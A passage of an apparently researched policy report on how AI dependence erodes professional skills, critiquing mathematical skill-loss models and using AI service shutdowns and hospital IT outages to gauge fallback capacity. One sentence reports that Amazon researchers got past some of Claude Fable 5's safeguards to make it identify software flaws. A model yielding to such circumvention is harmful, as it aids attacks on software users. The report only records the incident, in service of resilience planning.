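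The trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled include four with medical or dental trainees, who all took their final test without AI.

| Trainees | What they used ChatGPT for | Result compared with trainees without it, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 77 medical interns | Two weeks of teaching in children's heart disease | −0.07 |
| 110 medical students | A week of revision in orthopaedics | +0.40 |
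| 187 dental students | A week of training in operating skills, alongside videos | +0.67 |
| 70 dental students | An assignment on radiation biology | +0.52 |

These results are encouraging, but the trainees used AI to study. Never-skilling is a risk when AI does the work itself. A trainee radiologist who spends five years reading scans that software has already marked may not learn how to search an unmarked scan, even if ChatGPT helped them learn anatomy faster.

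Studies of people at work come closer to this situation. Contractor and Reyes describe a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting tool. Afterwards, senior lawyers did better work without the tool than they had before the experiment, but junior lawyers did not improve. The seniors may have known enough to learn from the drafts, while the juniors may have just accepted them. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test without AI than those who had learned without it.

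The two experiments give more reason to worry about trainees than the studies of medical students do, because the participants used AI to get a job done. But neither result means that juniors are bound to stop learning. The junior lawyers did not improve, which is different from getting worse, and three months is a small part of a career.

### Does the skill come back?

For a government that wants to stop using AI, the speed of recovery matters more than the size of the initial drop, but the main studies did not measure it. The Turkish students sat an exam at the end of each session and the American adults answered three questions, with no later follow-up in either study. The doctors in the Polish study were still using AI on other days when it ended in March 2022, so they never had a long period of unaided work in which to recover. Contractor and Reyes tested their students a week later,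 but the students did no retraining in between, and the test measured how much they had forgotten.

The studies therefore do not support Klein's warning that the loss is irreversible, but they also cannot confirm that an experienced radiologist would recover within a few months. A mathematical model of skill loss based on these results needs an estimate of recovery speed from another source.

Aviation has had the same problem for longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display,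 working out the next step and noticing instrument failures.

If medicine is similar, an endoscopist would keep the ability to steer the camera longer than the habit of working out where an adenoma might be hidden. Radiologists might be at greater risk of losing skill, because almost all their work is searching and judging. A teacher who had stopped planning lessons might still manage a class well but struggle to decide what to teach next. These are guesses based on a small study of a different profession.

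In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert on manual flying without waiting for proof. Bastani and colleagues describe the alert as advising pilots to minimise their use of autopilot. Airlines can also test pilots in simulators without risk to passengers. Hospitals could similarly test radiologists by having them read old scans, with known answers, without AI.

### From weaker individuals to a service that stops

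Individual performance can drop without stopping a national service from functioning. If AI caused the entire drop in Poland and every endoscopist in the country were affected equally, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients for every 1,000 examined without AI. Some of the patients whose adenomas were missed would later develop preventable cancers, but the colonoscopy service would continue.

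Such a service might still meet its minimum standard, since health services already tolerate a good deal of variation. Budzyń and colleagues cite a large trial in which about a quarter of endoscopists fell below the recommended detection rate.

To apply the restoration-time test, a government would need to know how far performance falls, how quickly it recovers, and how much work the remaining staff can do in the meantime. Existing studies give rough estimates of only the first.

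A better study could start with hospital departments that have used AI for several years. Researchers would choose half of them at random to work without it for three months, then swap the two groups. Budzyń and colleagues recommend this kind of design, a randomised crossover trial. Each week, the researchers would record how many scans the doctors reported, how long urgent patients waited and how many findings the doctors missed. To protect patients, the AI could check each report after the doctor had finished it, and a second doctor could settle any disagreement.

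The departments would have to manage with their own staff, as in a national interruption. The safety check might make doctors less careful, so they should also read some old scans without it.

Such a trial would have to be large, but a national health service could afford it. At the Polish detection rates, a study would need about 820 examinations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%. It would need about 3,200 in each group to detect that doctors had regained half of the lost six points. Nearly 20 centres as busy as the Polish ones would take three months to do that many, and more would be needed because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results.

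Studying trainees would require a separate, much longer trial. A training programme could randomly assign some trainees to report a fixed share of scans before seeing the AI's answer, and the rest to always see it first. Both groups would take a test without AI every year until they qualified. In radiology the full result would take five years, so a health service that wants it before redesigning its training would have to start the trial while AI is still optional.

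## A mathematical model of skill loss and its predicted threshold

Experiments that last a few weeks cannot show what happens to a profession over decades. Park, Kim and Han (2026) tried to predict this with a mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox*. The model predicts that once AI is about 85% as capable as human experts, people who rely on it will lose most of their own ability, and that regaining it would take centuries. The equations do produce a low-skill trap, but the estimate of centuries comes from a miscalculation.

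### The two equations

The model describes a population by H, its average capability without AI on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and D, the share of tasks it delegates to AI. K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

The equation for H subtracts forgetting from learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, so the learning term includes the factor 1 − D. They learn faster when they already know more (H + ε), but more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The constant α sets the overall speed of learning, and ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, allows a little learning even when H is zero. The last term, βHD, is forgetting, which speeds up when people delegate more and when they have more skill to lose.

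The equation for D describes how people decide what to delegate. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K − H), and γ sets how strongly they respond to this gap. They also copy each other, and δ multiplies the average delegation in the population, D̄, to set how strong this effect is. The factor D(1 − D) makes delegation change slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

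As long as K is below 1, the population can settle in either of two states: full capability with no delegation (H = 1, D = 0), or no capability with full delegation (H = 0, D = 1). A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each state. With the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and K = 0.90, this boundary passes through a balance point at about H = 0.96 and D = 0.06. A population that starts with 90% of full capability and delegates a tenth of its work is on the side that leads to total dependence. As K rises towards 1, the balance point moves towards full capability and no delegation, and at K = 1 the skilled state stops being stable.

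### Where the 0.85 comes from

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with 50 runs for each value of K. The AI failed at random in 5% of the steps.

| AI capability K | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Capability falls most steeply near K = 0.85, and varying the other constants kept the steepest point between about 0.82 and 0.92. The result is named after a paradox in ecology, in which a richer food supply for prey can destabilise the populations of both predator and prey.

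The equations alone have no threshold at 0.85, because the skilled state is stable for every K below 1. Park and colleagues explain the collapse by random fluctuations that push people across the boundary. The starting point probably matters at least as much. Their simulated people begin with H around 0.8 and D around 0.1, which is already on the dependent side of the boundary when K is 0.90. A population that started with more skill or less delegation could keep its skills with a better AI.

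The simulations also assume that AI can do 70% of cognitive tasks, a setting called scope. The paper uses scope to explain why calculators, which replace only arithmetic, did no comparable harm. But scope appears in neither equation, so readers cannot recompute the threshold from the equations alone.

Park and colleagues also tested what happens at K = 0.90 if the AI fails more often or if a rule makes people do part of their work without it.

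| Share of time without AI | Final capability, AI failures | Final capability, mandatory practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.127 | 0.159 |
| 10% | – | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.305 |
| 25% | 0.346 | – |
| 30% | – | 0.418 |
| 40% | – | 0.528 |

The practice figures start higher because those runs include the 5% of random failures. The paper's headline claim, that 20% practice preserves 92% more capability, is correct for 0.305 compared with 0.159. But the people with 20% practice began at about 0.8, so they still lost more than 60% of their ability and finished below 0.5, the paper's cutoff for resilience. Only the 40% rule kept people above that cutoff.

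Failures and practice both help because they make people do the work. Planned practice is better for a hospital, because an unplanned failure also leaves patients waiting.

### How long would recovery take?

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of work without it to recover. They estimate that regaining half of full capability from nothing would take about 2,000 time steps, or 1/(αε). This estimate assumes that people keep learning at their initial speed, but in the paper's equation they learn faster as they know more.

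If a government removes AI completely, D is zero and only the learning term remains:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Dividing both sides by (H + ε)(1 − H) and integrating from zero up to a target capability h gives the time needed:

t = ln[(h + ε) / (ε(1 − h))] / [α(1 + ε)]

For half of full capability (h = 0.5) and ε = 0.01, the logarithm is ln 102, or 4.62, and the recovery time is 4.6/α. The paper's 1/(αε) is 100/α, about 22 times as long. With the simulations' α of 0.05, recovery takes 92 steps instead of 2,000. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps, almost exactly the result of this formula for a population starting at H = 0.01.

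Converting steps into years is harder, because the paper uses α in different ways.

| Use of α | Value | Time to regain half of capability from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 0.05 per step of unstated length | 92 steps |
| Fit to school test scores | 0.013 per year, judging by the data (95% interval 0.008 to 0.038) | 350 years (120 to 570) |
| Fits to individual skills | Fixed at 1 and not used in the calculation | Unknown |

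The 350-year figure does not support the claim about centuries, because the fit to school scores also gives a very slow rate of forgetting, β = 0.004 per year. At that rate, a country that delegated completely for a decade would lose 4% of its capability and could regain it in about eight years without AI. Falling to 1% of full capability would take about 1,000 years. A country would lose a skill in a decade and need centuries to recover it only if it forgot at the speed assumed in one part of the paper and learned at the speed estimated in another.

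The 350 years also cannot be the time people need to learn mathematics. Children start school knowing almost none and learn it in about ten years. But they need teachers who know it, and the model does not include teachers. Slow learning would be a much more serious obstacle in a country whose last competent teachers had retired.

Otherwise, the trap persists because people keep delegating. When γ and δ are equal, people in the model reduce their delegation only if H is greater than K + D. Those who delegate everything can never meet that condition, so they never cut back. If a government banned AI until people had regained half their capability and then lifted the ban, with K at 0.90 they would start delegating again and lose what they had relearned. To prevent this, the ban would have to last about 135 steps, until they were as good as the AI. If the AI were as good as the best humans,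 no temporary ban would be long enough.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with different equations. In its model, when the share of work delegated to AI is fixed, skill settles at a single level wherever it starts. A separate low-skill trap appears only when people delegate more because they see the AI doing better. This is fairly good news for governments, because they can regulate delegation. Copenhagen, for example, still has a radiologist make the final decision on every mammogram.

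Even the shorter recovery time would be too long for a hospital that suddenly lost its AI. If a step is a week, 92 steps is about 21 months, but the hypothetical radiology department could withstand an interruption of only 34 days. Dependence can therefore be irreversible in practice even if the skill would return within a few years.

### Testing the model against school results

Park and colleagues estimated how quickly people forget four skills, using the classroom, colonoscopy and pilot studies and a study of satellite navigation. They based each estimate on a single observed decline, and one number can always be chosen to match one observation. They acknowledge that these fits have "zero degrees of freedom".

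Their main test uses PISA, in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares how 15-year-olds perform in reading, mathematics and science. They fitted the equation for H to 102 mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Nobody had measured how much thinking these students delegated, so they used the share of people online as a proxy for D. That share ranges from 2% in Indonesia in 2003 to 97% in Sweden in 2022.

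The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores with three parameters, but much of that variation consists of some countries always scoring higher than others. The equation needs a starting score for each country, which Park and colleagues leave out of the count of three, although they include starting levels when counting a rival model's parameters. Internet access is also a poor measure of delegation, since students can be online all day and still do their own homework. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so the data contain almost no use of AI chatbots.

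The next round of tests took place in 2025, when many students had such chatbots. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, published in September 2026, average mathematics scores fell by 9 points from 2022 across 35 member countries. The model also predicts a decline, but a smaller one. With β at 0.004, even complete delegation would lower a country's score by 1.2% in three years, or about 6 points from the 2022 average of 472.

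| Country | Change in mathematics score, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sweden | −18 |
| Finland | −15 |
| South Korea | −5 |
| Estonia | −2 |
| United Kingdom | −1 |
| Türkiye | +8 |
| United Arab Emirates | +21 |

Scores in Sweden and Finland fell about three times as much as the fitted model allows. Estonia and the United Kingdom are also highly connected, but their scores fell almost not at all, and scores in the United Arab Emirates, where nearly everyone is online, rose by about a year's worth of learning. Õpetajate Leht's *PISA 2025* (2026) reports that Estonia's average of 508 was the highest in Europe.

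Average science scores did not change significantly, although a chatbot can do science homework as easily as mathematics homework. This weakens the case for a higher β after 2022, which would assume that chatbots erode skills faster than the internet did, though they may still do so. The timing of the earlier decline also fits the model poorly. Across 23 countries with comparable results, the OECD found that mathematics scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. Smartphones and home internet had spread long before 2018, and the pandemic closed schools soon after. Reading scores fell by 14 points, which the OECD links to weaker attention and effort, including more students giving quick wrong answers.

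One pattern loosely fits the model. Between 2015 and 2025, mathematics scores fell by 22 points in OECD countries and by 8 elsewhere, according to the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*. OECD countries are richer and have been more connected for longer, but they also differ from the rest in many other ways.

The threshold is even harder to test. Park and colleagues measured K by dividing an AI model's exam score by a human expert's, capping the ratio at 1, and averaging over four exams. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in April 2025, so AI has been past the threshold for more than three years. On the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4 already scored the maximum of 1.00. If this ratio is the right measure, unaided medical skill stopped being stable in March 2023.

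Doctors still practise. The predicted collapse might be slow, but nobody can check this because the model's steps have no stated length. More likely, an AI's exam performance is a poor guide to how much of a doctor's work a hospital will give it, which also depends on the law, the cost and who is liable for mistakes. Park and colleagues treat their exam ratios as upper limits and describe the threshold as "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

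### Other models, other conclusions

People who delegate one skill may use the time to develop another. Park and colleagues tested this with a two-skill version of the model. Total capability rose slightly while the AI was good at only one skill, but both skills collapsed once the AI was good at both.

In other models, the trap can be avoided. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI, because their work becomes alike. If this loss outweighs the effect of declining skill, the trap disappears and people who use AI coexist with people who don't. That may protect novelists, but it would do little for radiology, where two reports on healthy lungs can read the same without being less useful.

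Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models individuals who copy whichever of their peers are doing better. Someone who gives up AI after long use begins with almost no skill, so others will copy that person only after he or she has relearned some of it. In one set of simulations, a population that relied on AI went back to unaided work only when AI-assisted work was worth less than about 0.32 of an expert's. When people relearned twice as fast, this threshold rose to 0.49. Forgetting four times as fast did not change the threshold, although faster forgetting made it easier to become reliant on AI. Returning to unaided work is hardest in models that follow only the population's average skill, as Park and colleagues' equations do.

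Lambiotte also simulated a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices. Assuming people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, an advantage lasting 15 weeks had no lasting effect, while one lasting 17 weeks left every simulated population reliant on AI after it ended. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, so the exact number of weeks means little, but the model shows how a supplier's introductory discount could have effects that outlast it, even if no contract binds the customer.

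*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds that AI help reduces people's long-run skill but lowers their output with AI only under certain conditions. A health service could therefore serve patients better every year while becoming less able to cope without AI. In the model that Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) present in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, AI can strengthen human thinking as well as weaken it, and they regard irreversible decline as an open empirical question.

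Some researchers worry more about society's shared knowledge than about individual skill. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) assesses a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who let AI solve their problems stop adding to shared knowledge, which can then collapse. It objects that the result depends on how readily people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured, and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge itself.

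### If the model were right

A government that believed the model would make professionals do some of their work without AI. The right amount depends on how fast they forget compared with how fast they learn. If a rule holds delegation at D, H settles at roughly 1 − βD/[α(1 − D)], or close to zero if that is negative. Under a rule that they do 20% of the work themselves, professionals would keep about 60% of full capability if they forgot at a tenth of the speed at which they learn, and almost nothing if they forgot at a quarter of that speed or faster. The simulations assume that people forget at 60% of the speed at which they learn, in which case they would have to do about 55% of the work themselves to keep half their capability. No one has measured this ratio for radiologists or teachers, so a ministry should not copy the 20% figure.

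Workers may need more practice as AI improves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that invests in its workers' skills and finds that workers must stay more involved to keep their skill when AI fails less often. A manager would probably be tempted to involve them less, since practice looks least necessary when the AI rarely fails.

Protection against skill loss should probably start with trainees, because in Huang and Vishnoi's model even modest delegation can lead someone with little skill into the low-skill state, while an expert can delegate more before that happens. There is also a case for letting some people work entirely without AI. In one of Lambiotte's examples, a unit of skill held by someone who works unaided contributed about three times as much to a population's recovery as the same skill held by an AI user.

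Working without AI could harm patients unless the AI checks each report afterwards, as in the hospital trial proposed earlier. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), another model of skill loss, does not count AI as a substitute for human thinking when it only teaches people or checks their work. A hospital that used AI only to check finished reports would give up much of the time that AI saves, but little of the accuracy.

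Practice keeps people skilled, but it does not ensure that there are enough skilled people. The ten readers left in the invented radiology department do more unaided work than even a 40% rule would require, but they are still too few to take over the AI's work. A practice rule would therefore need to be paired with a minimum number of staff.

The model also supports protecting training schemes, even in a country that delegates heavily. Park and colleagues suggest that apprenticeships, documentation and training programmes could keep ε, the ability to learn from nothing, above about 0.10. By the recovery formula, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.10 would cut the time to regain half of capability from 92 steps to 45, without anyone having to stop using AI in the meantime.

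## What happened when AI or hospital computing was suddenly unavailable

The radiology example assumed that AI could stop working without warning. Two of the most capable models on the market stopped this way in June 2026, and most customers waited almost three weeks to get them back. That year, the US government also tried to remove one company's AI from its own offices on a timetable. Nobody has reported that either event stopped a lesson or delayed a treatment, so the best evidence on how well staff cope comes from hospitals whose ordinary computers failed.

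### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defending computer systems.

Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday (10:21 pm in London) to stop every foreign national from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables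 Fable and Mythos AI models*, was reporting the shutdown by 12:25 the next morning. Customers therefore had at most seven hours' warning, and most had none.

Officials acted after Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify flaws in software. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Customers had no part in the dispute, and even a ministry that had kept to its contract would have lost access.

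The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were over 100 of these organisations, including federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

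The order made no exception for allies. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration quoted by Kahn, was astonished that it would keep Britain from using America's best models. Americans also lost access at first, but only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch". The commerce secretary wrote that the department could still reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

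During the same weeks, OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the US government's request. A health service that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI to get the newest model would again have found access restricted because of the US government. Having two suppliers protects a country if one company fails, but not if the government that regulates both decides to restrict them.

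The interruption still did little damage, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and hardly anyone had come to rely on the models. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The complaints in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) came from cybersecurity and technology firms, which had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in software. More than a hundred executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban.

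The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly access can end, but weak evidence of what would happen to a service that depended on it. As a rough estimate, if the invented radiology department had lost its AI for the same 19 days, its ten remaining readers would have ended with 9,500 unread scans. The oldest would have waited about 16 days, which is within the 28-day limit. But a hospital where AI alone read emergency scans overnight would have exceeded its four-hour limit by Saturday morning.

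The department's managers would also have had to act without knowing the interruption would last 19 days. Anthropic described the order as a misunderstanding and hoped to restore access soon. Managers might have waited a week before paying for outside readers if they believed this, or signed an expensive contract unnecessarily if they didn't.

Switching to another model can also take time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check before switching whether their own validation procedures, promises to customers or industry rules required a review. A teacher can move to another chatbot in a minute, but a hospital can switch quickly only if it has already tested the new model on its own patients' scans.

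### Removing Claude from the US government

The Pentagon allowed itself much more time to stop using Claude. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal bodies to stop using Anthropic's products, after a dispute in which the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). In early March the defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon and its contractors six months to phase out Claude.

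The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had given Claude to all its staff in December 2025, moved faster. FedScoop obtained an email warning staff that the department would disable it. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* reported that they could no longer log in by the following Monday. One employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, told NOTUS that this would "wipe out 18 months of efforts".

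HHS told staff to move their work to its other approved AI tools, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*, and the FDA began moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Google's Gemini. Because staff were switching to other companies' AI, the episode tested how much HHS depended on Anthropic, but it gives almost no evidence of how they would manage without AI.

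The Pentagon's phase-out of Anthropic's Claude provides a little evidence of what happens when an organization loses an AI system. Two weeks into the phase-out, Reuters interviewed staff, former officials and contractors for *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Some staff had gone back to searching large sets of data by hand in Excel, which was slower but still let them do the job. Developers were losing the automated assistants they had built on Claude, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, the military's intelligence and targeting software. One contractor's chief executive expected the security approval of replacement systems to take 12 to 18 months.

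Some staff also delayed on purpose because they thought Claude was better than the alternatives or expected the two sides to settle. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly for this reason. A ministry that orders its hospitals to stop using an AI system that doctors like should expect similar delays.

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude. An official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that it had moved around 90% of its classified work by 10 September. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of several systems, but had stopped using Claude by early October. This was slower than the order required but much faster than the most pessimistic forecast.

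Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Palantir's chief technology officer said the change had no operational impact. Palantir sells the software involved, so his claim isn't independent evidence, and the Pentagon has published no measurements. The Pentagon official who led the dispute told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the falling-out.

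Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing Claude takes minutes, but learning where the new model goes wrong is harder. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-trust machines, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Similarly, radiologists who have learned that one program often misses small wrist fractures could keep looking hard at wrists while a new program misses something in the chest.

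By late 2026, the government's position on Anthropic was inconsistent. In August, a district judge ruled that its actions against the company were unlawful (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Meanwhile, civilian agencies were buying Claude again.

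HHS, one of them, announced in October that it would give Anthropic a contract without competition so that it could keep using Claude. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) quotes the department's reasoning that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summaries. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, read this as an admission of dependence.

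In this report's terms, it is supplier lock-in. HHS had told its staff in March to do the same work with other tools, so it could function without Claude, but it seems to have found switching more trouble than staying. Agencies had first paid a token $1 for Claude, and the new government-wide deal charges them by use, at a 40% discount, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

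### Ordinary outages

Technical faults, as well as governments, can make AI services unavailable. On 10 June 2025 ChatGPT worked badly or not at all for more than ten hours after a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach for several hours. A Claude account would have been an unreliable backup for ChatGPT that day, but a small open-weight model running on a laptop would have kept working.

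These outages annoyed students and office workers, but they were too short to show how a school would cope without AI. A teacher whose chatbot is down for an afternoon can teach something else and return to the planned lesson the next day. Pupils in England were sitting A-levels the day ChatGPT failed, but they wrote them by hand, without AI.

Schools have had more trouble when they lost the platforms that store their work. On 20 October 2025 a failure at Amazon's cloud business took down Canvas, which many American universities and schools use to share course materials and collect assignments. Lecturers could not open their slides. A school that stores its lesson plans in an AI company's software would lose the plans as well as the AI if that software became unavailable.

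Doctors can type their own notes for a few hours. Longer interruptions are harder, and hospitals have had several of those.

### Three hospital computing failures

On 14 May 2021 criminals attacked Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) with ransomware, software that scrambles files so that attackers can demand payment to restore them. The HSE shut down all its computer systems to stop the ransomware spreading. Staff lost access to email, electronic test results and earlier scans. The Rotunda, a maternity hospital in Dublin, cancelled outpatient visits except for women at least 36 weeks pregnant. Public radiotherapy centres could not treat patients normally and sent some urgent cases to private hospitals.

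The attackers handed over a decryption key six days later without being paid. Even with the key, recovery took months. The HSE needed until 21 September to unlock all its servers and restore 99% of its applications, according to the review it commissioned from the accounting firm PwC.

On 3 June 2024, a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for hospitals and GP surgeries in south-east London. This attack was closer to losing AI than the Irish one was, because the hospitals kept their staff, their buildings and most of their computers but lost a single service that nearly everything else relied on. For many operations, surgeons could not get blood tests or matched blood quickly enough to operate safely.

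On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. In England, the update disrupted the record system used by most GP surgeries, and doctors wrote prescriptions by hand.

| Failure | How long it lasted | Care cancelled | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, Ireland, 2021 | Four months to restore 99% of applications | Appointments fell by up to 80% in some areas at first | No national count |
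| Synnovis, London, 2024 | Most services back by the autumn | 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures at the two worst-hit trusts | One death in which a delayed test result played a part; over 100 other patients harmed, mostly slightly |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Hours for most services, days for some | Many routine appointments and some operations | No national count |

The figures for cancelled care in London come from NHS England. King's College Hospital confirmed the death in June 2025. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result during the attack.

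Counts like these probably miss a good deal of harm, since a doctor may never learn that a late result harmed a patient. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay instead compared patients in hospitals hit by ransomware with similar patients elsewhere. They estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. In the first week of an attack, hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients.

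All these hospitals kept treating emergencies, mostly by cancelling other work, much as the hypothetical radiology department postponed its routine scans.

### How well paper worked

In Ireland, staff wrote notes and test requests by hand and carried results around the building. Most Irish hospitals still kept paper charts in 2021, which helped because doctors and nurses already knew how to use them. The Rotunda, which had to turn away so many women on the first day, was one of the few that had replaced paper with electronic records. One hospital is weak evidence, but its experience is consistent with the idea that hospitals cope better when staff already use the fallback.

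Working on paper was slow. When the systems came back, staff had to enter weeks of handwritten records into them while also catching up on postponed appointments.

Computer outages in hospitals have caused mistakes. For *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (2018), Larsen and colleagues searched about 80,000 American safety reports for incidents that happened while electronic records were down, and found 76. Almost half involved laboratory tests, and in many of these staff mixed up patients or a result did not reach the right doctor. In 46% of the incidents, the hospital had no procedure for working without the computers or staff did not follow it. Staff carried out the procedure successfully in only 28%.

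Those percentages cover only reported incidents, and a ward where the paper system worked smoothly would have had nothing to report, so they overstate how often paper fails. They are better evidence that a written procedure alone is of little use, which was Shelby's complaint about "fictional" fallbacks.

Without quick blood matching, London hospitals used more type O blood, which is safe for nearly everyone. This drew on a reserve that the whole country shared. NHS Blood and Transplant appealed for donors within a week, and by late July stocks were so low that it asked hospitals across England to restrict their use of type O.

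### What a fallback for AI would need

Hospitals should have plans for operating without AI, just as they have backup generators, according to Perez's *Potential downsides of healthcare's growing dependence on AI*, a column in an American hospital finance magazine. The comparison is good, except that a generator starts by itself. A manual procedure works only if enough people remember how to do it, so practice is the most important part of such a plan.

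Hospitals can practise working without AI more easily than working without computers. Switching off patient records for a drill would put patients at risk. But a hospital could hide its scan-reading AI's results from the radiologists for one night and use them only to check finished reports, as in the trial proposed earlier. The hospital would learn how many scans its night staff can read without AI, though work would be slower that night.

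Drills should include nights and weekends, because the June order came on a Friday evening. They should also include the newest staff, because experienced radiologists who do well in a drill may be relying on skills they learned before AI arrived, and they will eventually retire.

Printed materials are cheap, and wards already keep blank charts and telephone lists for computer failures. A school could keep textbooks, a few weeks of printed lessons and the mark schemes for its coursework. These would be enough where the teachers know their subjects, but not in a school with no physics teacher.

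Spare capacity costs more, and other hospitals and laboratories can't always provide it. London hospitals could send some samples to laboratories that were still working, and Irish cancer patients could go to private hospitals. A nationwide loss of AI would leave no unaffected hospitals or laboratories to help, so a health ministry has to plan spare capacity for the whole country.

A second AI model may be the best fallback for a short interruption. It is safest to run it on the hospital's own computers, because the Cloudflare fault and the US government's restrictions each affected two companies. Staff would need to have used it before, for the reason Lauren Kahn gives.

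### Where the comparison breaks down

A hospital that lost its AI in 2026 would still have its patients' records and test results, which the Irish hospitals did not have. An AI interruption would therefore almost certainly lead to fewer deaths and cancellations than there were in these cases.

The comparison could be too optimistic in ten or twenty years. The doctors who lost their computers in 2021 still knew how to interpret a scan or choose a drug, so they needed paper only to pass information to people who understood it. If a hospital had relied on AI to make those judgements, paper forms would not replace them. None of the three failures tested this, because the hospitals used computers for record-keeping and communication while people still made the decisions.

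Hospital computing failures are also temporary, and everyone involved wants the systems back, so staff will work late and patients will put up with delays for a few weeks. A government that withdraws AI because it has found a serious fault, or that loses access in a long political dispute, may not be able to tell them when it will return. Overtime and postponed appointments can keep a service running for 19 days, or even for a whole summer, as in Ireland, but a service that has to manage without AI for years needs more staff.

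## Governments and school districts that withdrew from digital and AI programmes

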